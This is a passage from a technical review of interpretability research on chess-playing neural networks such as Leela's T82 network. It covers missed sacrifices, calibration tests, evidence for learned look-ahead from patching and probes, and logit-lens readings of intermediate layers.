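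Sandmann and colleagues also averaged the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, to calculate what it should predict for the original position if the policy chose the next move. The result was a 23.0 per cent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. The two heads are thus consistent with each other, and both underrate the position. The value head learns from games in which a search chooses the moves, so its estimate should be much higher if that search would usually find the sacrifice. This makes a penalty confined to the policy head unlikely. Either a penalty in the shared layers or a lack of calculation could affect both heads.

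Sandmann and colleagues combine two of the explanations. They suggest that training produces priors that are "right in expectation", as under justified caution, and that these priors override correct solutions in unusual positions. Whether overriding them is an error depends on how reliable the network's calculation is.

### How justified caution can look like an excess penalty

Suppose that 2 per cent of the moves that give up material in some set of positions are best. The network has an internal signal that fires for 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a move is best when the signal fires is

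P(best | signal) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

Of 10,000 such moves, 200 are best, and the signal fires for 180 of those and for 490 of the 9,800 bad moves. A network that plays something else whenever the signal fires is right to avoid the move 490 times and wrong 180 times, even though the signal detects nine in ten of the good sacrifices.

With the same numbers, correcting for the rarity of good sacrifices can look like an override. If an intermediate layer had the signal but treated good and bad sacrifices as equally likely beforehand, it would give a move with a positive signal a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent, of being good. A later layer that corrected for the true rate would lower this to 27 per cent, and another move would probably rank first. A researcher who compared the layers would then see the winning move ranked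 first in the intermediate layer but not in the later one.

In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the two parts add. The signal contributes +2.9 and the rarity of good sacrifices −3.9, for a total of −1.0, which corresponds to 27 per cent. The −3.9 applies equally to every move that gives up material. It is a penalty on sacrifices, but a correct one, because it reflects how rare good sacrifices are. A network with an excess penalty might subtract 5.1 instead, which would leave the same moves at about 10 per cent. Both networks have the signal, lower the move's probability late and play a different move.

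Puzzles make a learned bias even harder to tell apart from justified caution, because a sacrifice becomes a puzzle only if it works. Only the 180 good moves with a positive signal could become puzzles, not the 490 bad ones. An intervention that made sacrifices more attractive would recover many of the 180 under either explanation. If the caution is justified, the intervention would also cause new mistakes among the 490, but a test on sacrifice puzzles would not reveal them.

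The amount of caution that is justified depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. If the signal fired for only 1 per cent of bad sacrifices instead of 5, a positive signal would justify 65 per cent confidence that the sacrifice is good. At 0.1 per cent, it would justify 95 per cent. Caution is therefore plausibly justified for long or unclear lines, where the network's calculation may well be unreliable. It is much harder to defend for a checkmate in two moves, because if the network has actually checked all of Black's replies, the rarity of good sacrifices should hardly matter.

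### A calibration test

A policy is *calibrated* if the moves to which it gives, say, 10 per cent are best 10 per cent of the time. To test for an excess penalty, researchers could take moves with equal probability and check whether the sacrifices among them are best more often than the quiet moves. In the invented example, the network with the excess penalty gives 10 per cent to sacrifices that are best 27 per cent of the time, while quiet moves at 10 per cent would be best about 10 per cent of the time. If the caution were justified, the two groups would be best equally often. The quiet moves serve as a control, because a policy can be overconfident or underconfident in general, which would affect both groups.

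The positions would have to come from ordinary games, preferably the network's own self-play. Sandmann and colleagues compared the policy's probabilities with Stockfish's evaluation of every legal move in the forgotten puzzles. On average, the policy gave 16.9 per cent to the solution and 27.0 per cent to losing moves combined. Even a perfectly calibrated policy would appear to underestimate the solutions on this sample, because the researchers selected only positions in which the solution is the best move.

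The set of sacrifices would also have to include those that fail. The working rule classifies a puzzle by its principal variation, which starts with the best move, so it finds a sacrifice only when that is the best move. For this test, a strong engine would have to calculate the best line after each legal move and compare the resulting material balance with that of the best alternative. Any move that gives up material would count, including plain blunders, because leaving those out would repeat the selection problem.

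Researchers could compare the policy's predictions for sacrifices with the visit shares from self-play or with the results of a much longer search. The fairest test of the network is whether sacrifices receive a larger share of visits in self-play than the policy predicts, because visit shares are its training target. The longer search would give a better idea of which move is best. If the policy underrated sacrifices only when compared with the longer search, the network would have copied a bias from the self-play search instead of adding its own.

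The test would be most informative at moderate probabilities. In the puzzle with the rook capture on g7, T82 gives most losing moves between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent each, whether they lose quickly or slowly. Probabilities this low are weak evidence of how the network compares one bad move with another.

Passing the test would not rule out every kind of bias. A policy that ignored its internal signal and gave each of the 10,000 sacrifices in the example a probability of 2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, since 2 per cent of them are best. But 27 per cent of the 670 moves with a positive signal are best, compared with 0.2 per cent of the rest. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the comparison separately for moves with and without signs of calculation inside the network. This would also help to identify a policy that lacks the calculation, which can pass the basic test in the same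 way but has no signal to find.

The test would also need another control group, made up of checks and captures that keep the material balance intact. Sacrifices are usually checks or captures, so a policy that underrated all forcing moves would fail the test even if it had no specific bias against losing material. If the control moves were also best more often than the policy predicted, and by the same margin, the bias would be against forcing moves in general.

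## Calculation inside the network: evidence for and against look-ahead

A policy network's learned preference can override a winning line only if the network has found that line, which it must do in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether T82 does anything like calculation in that pass. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight to force checkmate. Black's king is on h8, and White's queen guards g8, the king's escape square. The knight moves to g6 with check, and Black's only reply is to capture it with the h7 pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4.

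A network could choose the knight move by *pattern recognition*. It may have learned from many similar positions that a knight check on g6 tends to win when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could also learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Each exception would have to come up often enough in training for the network to learn it, so a network that relies on pattern recognition should do badly on combinations that are rare in its training data.

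In *look-ahead*, the network represents the rook move to h4 before the knight has moved, and this representation raises the score of the knight move. Researchers would have evidence of look-ahead if they could read the rook move from the activations and if damaging its representation lowered the probability of the knight move.

*Search* means comparing several lines and passing the values of their final positions back to the first move. Suppose move A allows two replies, worth +0.9 and −0.5 to the player, and move B allows replies worth +0.2 and +0.3. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, so A is worth −0.5 and B +0.2. If researchers could hide the −0.5 reply from a network that searches, it should switch from B to A. Raising B's +0.3 to +0.6 should not change its choice, because the opponent would still pick the +0.2 reply.

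Pattern recognition and look-ahead can overlap. A pattern that requires h4 to be free and unguarded contains information about the rook move, so damaging that information would also lower the probability of the knight move. Much of the disagreement in this literature is therefore about how general the mechanism is.

### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Surface features are enough to solve many of these, so they used a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, to remove the easy ones. They dropped every puzzle in which the weak network assigned a probability above 10 per cent to any of the solver's moves. T82 had to assign each of these moves at least 50 per cent, because a network that fails a puzzle may not represent its solution. The weak network also had to assign at least 50 per cent to the opponent's first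 reply, so that there was only one follow-up to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) remained.

This filter increases the proportion of puzzles with sacrifices, probably because the weak network does especially badly on them. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that the solver has just moved, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. Some of these captures are part of ordinary exchanges, but many take a sacrificed piece.

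For each puzzle, a program then created an altered board on which the solution fails for a reason that is hard to spot. It tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, which gave a few hundred candidates per position. It kept a change only if T82's probability for the solution fell below 10 per cent while the move's log-odds in the weak network fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these often just create an even stronger move. It then chose the remaining change that affected the weak network's policy least. In the example, the altered board differs on h6, presumably by an extra pawn, which would stand between the rook on h4 and the king.

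Changing the board would also require changing the history of earlier positions to match. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning the network to play without the history, which did not weaken its play.

### From h4 to g6

*Activation patching* shows where the network stores the information that distinguishes the two boards. Researchers run the network on both boards, then run it on the original again, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. The later layers compute their output from the replaced activations. If the knight move loses probability, the original activations held information the network used to favor that move.

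In an early layer, the most important square in the example is h6, where the boards differ. Around layer 10 it is h4, an empty square that the knight doesn't move to but the rook later will. In a late layer it is g6, since the policy head calculates a move's score from its origin and destination squares.

The same pattern holds on average across the 22,500 puzzles. Patching the follow-up square, where the solver's second move will land, lowers the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 at layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

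For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, and the average reduction was only 0.55 (from 50 to 37 per cent). This is a demanding comparison because the most damaging square can differ from puzzle to puzzle.

One attention head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, seems to carry information from the follow-up square to the square of the first move. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 links these two squares. Setting this weight to zero lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero has a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the single weight matters less, so the information must also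 travel by other routes.

Jenner and colleagues found other heads whose attention resembles piece moves. Of 360 heads, 22 match knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up move from carrying information out of the follow-up square. The log-odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. T82 apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece will do after it arrives on a square.

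All these effects are stronger when the opponent captures on the square of the first move. In the other 17 per cent of puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the remaining 4,095 combined. The best evidence for look-ahead therefore comes from sacrifices and exchanges, but only from those that T82 solves. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles that T82 fails to solve.

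In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner says that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. He guesses that look-ahead is always present to some extent, but that the network often chooses its move from simpler cues alone. The experiments also don't establish the order in which T82 calculates. It might work back from the checkmate to a move that prepares it, or evaluate what could follow each candidate move.

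### Reading the follow-up from the activations

Patching shows that the follow-up square matters, but not that the network represents the move itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find the follow-up square among all 64. For each square y, it calculates

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y is the list of 768 activations for square y, h_t is the list for the square t of the first move, and training fits the matrices U and V and the constant c. An exponential formula like the policy head's turns the scores into probabilities. The probe has the same form as an attention score because L12H12 suggested the design. A second probe finds the square that the piece comes from.

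Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rises through the layers and peaks at 92 per cent after layer 12. They describe this as predicting the move two turns ahead, though the figure measures accuracy in predicting the square where that move lands. A probe trained the same way on a copy of T82 with random weights reaches 15 per cent.

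The random network rules out that the probe solves the puzzles by itself. But a trained network also encodes which squares each piece attacks, and a probe might combine such facts into a good guess about the follow-up even if the network never does. The random network is a weaker control for that possibility. Jenner acknowledged to Filan that the probe alone would be hard to interpret. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes T82 play worse, but so do random changes of other kinds. It would be much stronger evidence if adding a direction from the probe made the network prepare a different follow-up, but Jenner's team has no such result.

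### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer solutions, reusing the filtered puzzles and adding 2,200 with seven-move solutions. For the reused puzzles, the paper gives the weak network's thresholds as 5 and 70 per cent instead of 10 and 50. It reports that T82 processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting moves by both sides, so the seventh is the solver's fourth.

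The fifth move's square has a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle, but the seventh move's square has only a small effect. A probe for the seventh move also does little better on T82 than on a random network. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what T82 represents and far from typical.

How much a future square matters depends heavily on where the pieces go. The effect is largest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the solver continues elsewhere, as in the example with the knight and rook. It is smaller when all three moves go to different squares, and smallest when the solver captures the piece that has just replied. Cruz found the same order for the solver's next move and the one after, which suggests that T82 uses similar mechanisms at different distances. It also seems to use different mechanisms for different tactics. L12H12 matters most when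 the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't.

Probes could also find the squares of the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no clear effect. This leaves a gap in the evidence for search, because search requires comparing the opponent's possible replies.

To test whether T82 considers more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which the policy gave at least 30 per cent probability to each of two first moves, with a clear continuation after each. Only about 600 of four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Damaging the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network evidently has information about both lines at once.

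The network doesn't have to compare the lines to produce this result, because the moves' probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose two moves have 45 per cent each and all the others have 10 per cent together. If damage to one line lowers the score of its first move by 1, the rival move's probability rises from 45 to 63 per cent, though its own score stays the same. L12H12 also seems to handle the two lines separately.

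Jenner described a test to Filan that comes closer to search. In a few hand-made positions with two ways to start a mating attack, T82's evaluation stayed high when one was disabled but dropped when both were. A network that takes the better of two lines should behave this way. The team never turned the test into a systematic experiment because suitable positions are hard to find automatically.

One of Cruz's hand-made positions is directly relevant to missed sacrifices. White has two ways to force checkmate in two moves, but T82 chooses neither. L12H12 still attends mainly to the squares of the mating lines, though weakly. When Cruz changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, T82 preferred the mating moves and the attention became much stronger. The weak attention in the first version could mean that the network detected a win but played something else, or that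 it barely detected the checkmates. Attention weights show only where information could flow, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

### Separate features for rival moves

L12H12 and the piece heads are a small part of the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues try to trace a move through all of BT4. A single number in the activations is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so they trained simpler substitutes for both stages of every layer. Each substitute has 16,384 *features*, of which only 30 can be active on a square at a time. This limit makes many of the features recognisable, such as one that marks the squares an opposing rook defends along its rank.

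To explain a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature's contribution in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the activation of the later one. This gives a graph that leads from the pieces on the board to the move.

In one position, BT4 chooses a knight check on g6 with the same rook checkmate on h4 to follow. The graph for the knight move includes the h7 pawn's defence of g6, which is the reason the knight will be lost. It also includes a group of features for a rook attack on h4, and a feature in one of the last layers that passes this information to g6. The cost of the sacrifice and its justification therefore both reach the square from which the policy head scores the move. This agrees with the results from T82, though it is a single case. (In another position,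 a feature for one of White's own pawns counts against a checkmate in one.)

Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the policy's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, an overlap of 7.05 per cent (the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). Random sets would overlap by 0.17 per cent. The overlap was 1.63 per cent when the policy clearly preferred one move, 8.39 per cent when its preference was slight, and 13.7 per cent when both moves started from the same square. Removing a feature affected later features for the same move much more than those for the rival move.

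Lin and colleagues call this separation parallel reasoning. Part of it must come from the design of the policy head, and they note that the influential features gather on a move's origin and destination squares in the later layers. A network with a separate pattern detector for every type of move would also show little overlap. The result is good evidence that BT4 assesses each move largely independently, but not that it calculates lines for each one. The substitute layers are also imperfect copies of the originals, and in places they miss more than a third of the variation in a layer's output.

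### Skill and depth in the network

If strong play required more calculation, a network might need more of its layers to produce it. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tested a similar idea in Maia-3, a network whose input includes an Elo rating, so the same weights can play like a beginner or an expert. Maia-3 learned to imitate human players from their games, so it provides only indirect evidence about self-play networks.

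Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2,500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. The heads' average layer, weighted by these changes, shows how deep in the network the influential heads are. If the heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the average would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest ratings. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved by 0.52 to 0.55. For blunders, it moved by 0.2 to 0.3 layers even though they became less likely as the rating rose, so confidence in the move can't explain the shift. Two heads in later layers accounted for much of the change with knight forks. One of them attends along knight moves from a valuable piece to the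 squares from which a knight could fork it.

Results on other puzzles suggest that the shift to deeper layers does not reflect calculation of longer lines, although Litman compares it with research showing that human experts plan further ahead. After the shift for the best alternative move is subtracted, the shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, which need no calculation of later moves, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three. For sacrifices it was 0.01, the only figure among the 13 puzzle themes that was indistinguishable from zero. Higher settings seem to bring in more specialised knowledge of piece geometry, and Maia-3 shows no sign of handling sacrifices at a special depth.

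### The case for patterns

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a network with multi-move patterns would produce all of Jenner and colleagues' results. Such a pattern includes the squares that pieces must be able to reach later. A network that recognises the knight sacrifice this way relies on information about whether h4 is available, so it will fail if researchers damage that information. The experiments show that the network has this information and depends on it, but the network could have obtained it without a general procedure for playing out moves.

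The two explanations make different predictions about the value head. A player who chooses a move because they have seen the checkmate also knows that they are winning. p.b. therefore tested whether Leela's estimated chance of winning is high when its policy finds the right move. The positions came from 193,704 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition. Composed problems rarely resemble positions from games, so general calculation should have an advantage over learned patterns. Removing problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move left 1,895, all with White to move and win.

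The policy found the first move in slightly more than half of the mating problems. Even in those it solved, the value head gave White only about a 40 per cent chance of winning, regardless of how long the checkmate took, compared with about 30 per cent in those it failed. The policy also solved long checkmates more often than short ones, though one would expect a player who calculates to do better on the short ones.

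The value head's estimates depended strongly on material. When White was far enough behind in material, the average estimated chance of winning dropped to zero, even though White had a forced win and the policy had chosen the first move of it. If the network had calculated the checkmate, the missing pieces should not have affected the estimate. In these positions, the value head's estimates were apparently based on material and general activity, and the policy's correct choices were mostly good guesses. p.b. concedes that the network may sometimes look ahead, but concludes that calculation can't account for a substantial part of its strength.

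In the discussion below the post, a member of Jenner's team replied that the problems were probably too hard, and that Leela might get many first moves right because they look natural, without calculating why they win. The original study had used a weak network to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected the opposite objection, that it would select exactly the positions transformers are bad at. The team member also conceded that look-ahead plausibly contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

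The reply explains why average confidence is low, but it less easily explains why there isn't a minority of positions with high confidence. If Leela had calculated even a quarter of the wins it found, its estimates for those positions should be noticeably high, but p.b. saw no large difference between the distributions for solved and unsolved problems. Perhaps the policy uses look-ahead that the value head doesn't. That would be a weaker claim than the one in the conference version of the paper, where Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead for the "policy and value network". Running the value head on their 22,500 filtered puzzles would be easy and a fairer test than using composed problems.

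The finding about long checkmates is weaker evidence. As p.b. notes, composers of short problems tend to put the surprise in the first move. In Miłosz and colleagues' tests, BT4's accuracy falls as checkmates get longer, and Lin and colleagues found the same on ordinary Lichess puzzles. Neither trend can establish whether the network looks ahead, because long patterns are also rarer in training than short ones and so harder to learn.

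### Ladders in Go

The *ladder* in Go is a simple case in which a network can predict the result of a long forced line. The attacker threatens to capture a chain of stones on every move, and the defender can only extend the chain diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured. If another of the defender's stones lies in the path, the chain escapes, so the right move can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

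Leela Zero, the Go program from which Lc0 developed, can distinguish clear ladders from blocked ones without search, at least in simple cases. In a set of 50 paired positions, its policy typically gives the attacking move a probability of about 40 per cent when the ladder's path is clear and 3 per cent when a stone blocks it. One of the network's 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board, carries most of the information behind this difference. Copying only that channel's values in the first five layers from the blocked position into the clear one lowers the move's probability from about 40 per cent to about 6 per cent.

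Leela Zero's network judges whether a ladder works almost as soon as information from a distant stone on the diagonal can arrive, and it has separate mechanisms for ladders in each of the four diagonal directions. A general procedure for playing out moves wouldn't need four versions. The network more likely checks the diagonal for a stone, which gives the right answer without representing each of the ladder's many moves.

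### Look-ahead without proof of search

The evidence supports look-ahead, at least in tactical positions that T82 solves. The network contains information about a particular future move, and damaging that information changes the move it chooses now. The evidence does not show that the network searches, since none of the experiments shows it choosing the opponent's best reply and passing the value of the resulting position back to the first move.

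Whether this look-ahead is general calculation or a large stock of patterns remains open, and Cruz says the available methods can't be used to distinguish them. p.b. thinks a clear answer would require control over the training data. Researchers could, for example, teach a network the moves of a particular mating attack but withhold every evaluation of positions where it is possible. A network that calculates could still recognise the win by following the moves to checkmate.

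Whether the network looks ahead or relies on stored patterns matters for missed sacrifices, because stored patterns are more likely to give false alarms in unusual positions. To support the claim of an excess penalty on giving up material, researchers would have to show that the network represents the follow-up in the positions where it rejects the sacrifice, and that this representation is reliable in such positions.

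## Correct moves found in middle layers and dropped at the end

If T82 finds winning sacrifices and then overrides them, it should show signs of look-ahead in positions where its final policy prefers the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues searched for such positions by working out which move the policy would prefer at each stage of the network. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranks first partway through the network but not at the end. They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead tests on these puzzles. The interpretation of the results depends heavily on how one reads a move choice from an unfinished computation.

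### The logit lens

A transformer's output head normally reads the residual stream only after the last layer. The *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, applies the head earlier. (Logits are the scores that the head converts into probabilities.) The reading for layer k is

scores_k = head(N(h_k))

where h_k is the running total after layer k and N is the rescaling that the head expects. In most transformers, the result is the same as running the network to the end with the outputs of all later layers set to zero, so it shows what the network would predict if those layers contributed nothing.

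T82 needs a modified version because it rescales the total inside every layer as well. Each layer computes

h′ = N(α·h + A(h))

h_new = N(α·h′ + F(h′))

where A is the output of the attention stage and F the output of the feed-forward stage. The constant α = (2 · 15)^(1/4), or about 2.34, gives the existing total more weight than the new output. N is *layer normalisation*. For each square, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β.

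To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set A and F to zero in all later layers. They keep the normalisations and their scales, but recalculate the means and standard deviations from the reduced total. The constant α then has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. They also remove the later layers' offsets, which they regard as part of those layers' contribution. Keeping the offsets changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and leaves nearly the same puzzles in the forgotten set.

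The scales can have a large cumulative effect on readings from early layers. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so a reading after layer 13 passes through two more normalisations, and a reading after layer 0 passes through 28. Suppose one of the 768 numbers has a scale of 1.1 each time and the others have a scale of 1. Relative to the others, that number grows by a factor of 1.1² = 1.21 after layer 13 and 1.1²⁸ ≈ 14 after layer 0. In the full network, layer 0's contribution goes through the same scales, so leaving them out would give the policy head numbers in proportions that never occur in normal use.

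A common alternative for language models is the tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). The format in which a network stores information can drift from layer to layer, so the plain lens may misread the earlier ones. The tuned lens therefore learns a matrix W_k and an offset b_k for each layer, which translate h_k into the format of the last layer:

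scores_k = head(W_k·h_k + b_k)

Training adjusts W_k and b_k until these scores match the network's final output as closely as possible. If layer 10 scores one move highest and the full network another, the difference counts as an error that training is meant to reduce. Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study these differences, so they used the version without trained parameters, although it does not correct for drift.

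### How well each layer plays

The readings play recognisable chess. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the readings at the input, after each layer and at the end. Each pair played 400 games from 200 openings, and each reading always played its most probable move. Stockfish ended a game once one side was more than 13 pawns ahead.

| Reading | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
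| Layer 2 | 730 |
| Layer 4 | 908 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 7 | 1028 |
| Layer 9 | 1055 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Between layers 5 and 11, the readings gain only 124 Elo. The last three layers add 1,151, more than all the earlier ones together. Blitz ratings against other programs on Lichess follow the same pattern, rising from 545 at the input to 815 after layer 5, 946 after layer 11 and 2,099 for the full network. Sampling moves from the readings' probabilities leaves their order of strength nearly unchanged.

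The preferred type of move also changes with depth, from captures in the early layers to checks in later ones and positional moves in the last. In one puzzle that T82 solves, Black wins material by sacrificing a bishop on h2. After layer 3, an immediate capture on e3 has a probability of 87 per cent and the sacrifice less than 1 per cent. The sacrifice reaches 51 per cent after layer 12 and 93 per cent at the end, so the late layers evidently don't lower the probability of every sacrifice.

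The network arrives less directly at the knight sacrifice that Jenner and colleagues used as their main example. A queen check leads after layer 0, and a rook move that attacks Black's queen has a probability of 69 per cent after layer 4. The knight move first takes the lead after layer 9, with 15 per cent. It rises to 53 per cent after layer 12, falls to 33 per cent after layer 13 and finishes at 71 per cent. Most of the rise comes in the layers where, according to the patching experiments, information about the rook's later move to h4 reaches the knight's destination on g6.

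Sandmann and colleagues also compared each reading's ranking of all the legal moves with the full network's ranking, using 10,000 positions from computer games. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of move pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. With four moves there are six pairs, so one reversed pair gives τ = 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67. The median τ is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises steeply. In the 2025 version of the paper, the same measure rises almost linearly through the layers of GPT-2, an older language model. T82 thus seems to settle most of its ranking very late, or at least to put it into a form the lens can read only then.

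### Which puzzles count as forgotten

A puzzle counts as *forgotten* if the correct move ranks first, by any margin, after at least one intermediate layer but not in the final output. The paper's figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 standard puzzles are forgotten, roughly two-fifths of those that T82 fails.

To get a larger set, Sandmann and colleagues went back to the 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them much as Jenner and colleagues had done. The solution had to be at least three moves long, counting both sides, and could not start with an immediate checkmate. The weak network had to give the correct first move a probability below 5 per cent and the opponent's reply one above 70 per cent. They then selected the forgotten puzzles in which T82 also gives each of the solver's later moves more than 50 per cent once the position arises, which left 8,648. The corresponding filter for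 puzzles that T82 solves left 23,601.

The requirement for the later moves excludes puzzles in which T82 wouldn't continue correctly after the sacrifice, but it can't show that T82 had calculated the continuation before sacrificing.

Lichess puzzle DsaGi, with the rook capture on g4, is one of the most dramatic cases. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, of the winning sacrifice and four other moves.

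| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 | 0.7 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 61.0 | 12.1 |
| Rook check on f1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.9 | 40.4 |
| Rook to h1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 23.0 |
| Bishop to h8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 17.6 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pawn to a4 | 88.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

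The sacrifice ranks first from layer 2, and its probability peaks at 88 per cent after layer 10. Its log-odds then fall by 1.4 in layer 13 and by another 2.4 in the last layer, which leaves it third behind two rook moves that keep the material but give up the win.

The timing complicates the idea that T82 calculated the sacrifice and then rejected it. The move already has a probability of 72 per cent after layer 4, long before the layers in which Jenner and colleagues found information about follow-up moves reaching the first move. At that stage, the network may favour it just because it is a capture that gives check. Look-ahead could still explain why it remains the top move in later layers.

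Other forgotten puzzles look different. In one, a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two moves has a probability of 57 per cent after layer 13 but finishes at 35.99 per cent, just behind a pawn move at 36.12 per cent. In another, the winning pawn check has less than 1 per cent after layers 9, 10 and 12. It rises to 42 per cent after layer 13, the only layer where it ranks first, and ends at 11 per cent.

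The correct move typically loses much less probability than in DsaGi. Across the forgotten puzzles, its median probability falls from 26 per cent after layer 13 to 16 per cent in the final output. In the solved puzzles, it rises from 47 to 80 per cent between the same two points.

### Look-ahead on moves that T82 rejects

For the patching experiment, Sandmann and colleagues needed a new rule for choosing the altered boards, because in many forgotten puzzles the correct move's probability is already close to the 10 per cent limit that Jenner and colleagues used. They required the alteration to lower the correct move's log-odds by at least 1 while leaving the weak network's policy almost unchanged. The program found a suitable board for 7,460 puzzles. In 5,597 of them, the altered square and the destination squares of the relevant moves were all different, so their effects could be compared.

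The results resemble those for solved puzzles. Replacing the activations on the follow-up square or on the first move's destination lowers the correct move's score much more than replacing those on other squares. Sandmann and colleagues count look-ahead as present in a puzzle if replacing the activations on the follow-up square has a larger effect than 95 per cent of replacements on random squares. By this standard, it is present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles. The altered boards were chosen to lower the move's score, so replacing the activations on some square had to have an effect. The effect at the follow-up square is informative because nothing on that square differs between the two boards.

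On forgotten puzzles, the bilinear probes find the follow-up square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Part of this gap must come from the positions, because probes on a network with random weights also do worse on forgotten puzzles. The rest could mean that T82 represents the follow-up less clearly when it rejects the correct first move. The probes start from the destination of that move, which helps them. On forgotten puzzles, the researchers have to supply this square because T82 has chosen a different move.

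The single weight in attention head L12H12 that links the follow-up square to the first move's destination also matters in forgotten puzzles. Setting it to zero lowers the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of them. In 61.6 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this has a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. Cruz had linked four other heads to look-ahead. Two of these, L12H17 and L13H3, show a similar pattern, and the two in layer 11 show no visible effect.

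None of these tests shows that look-ahead makes the correct move rank first in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues therefore cut the weight in L12H12 and checked whether the move still ranked first after layer 13. They used the 2,068 puzzles in which the correct move normally ranks first at that point and the patching test had found look-ahead. As a control, they cut the largest other attention weight in the same head.

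| Puzzles | Weights cut | Correct move loses the lead | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,068 with look-ahead present | L12H12 | 29.9% | 5.8% |
| 2,068 with look-ahead present | L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| All 3,781 with the correct move leading | L12H12 and L13H3 | 32.2% | 8.4% |

L13H3 acts as a partial backup, which is why cutting both weights has a larger effect. The correct move often leads only narrowly, with a median probability of 39 per cent, so even unrelated damage can change the top move. By a stricter measure, cutting both weights lowers the correct move's log-odds by more than 1 in 26.6 per cent of the 2,068 puzzles, compared with 1.7 per cent for the control.

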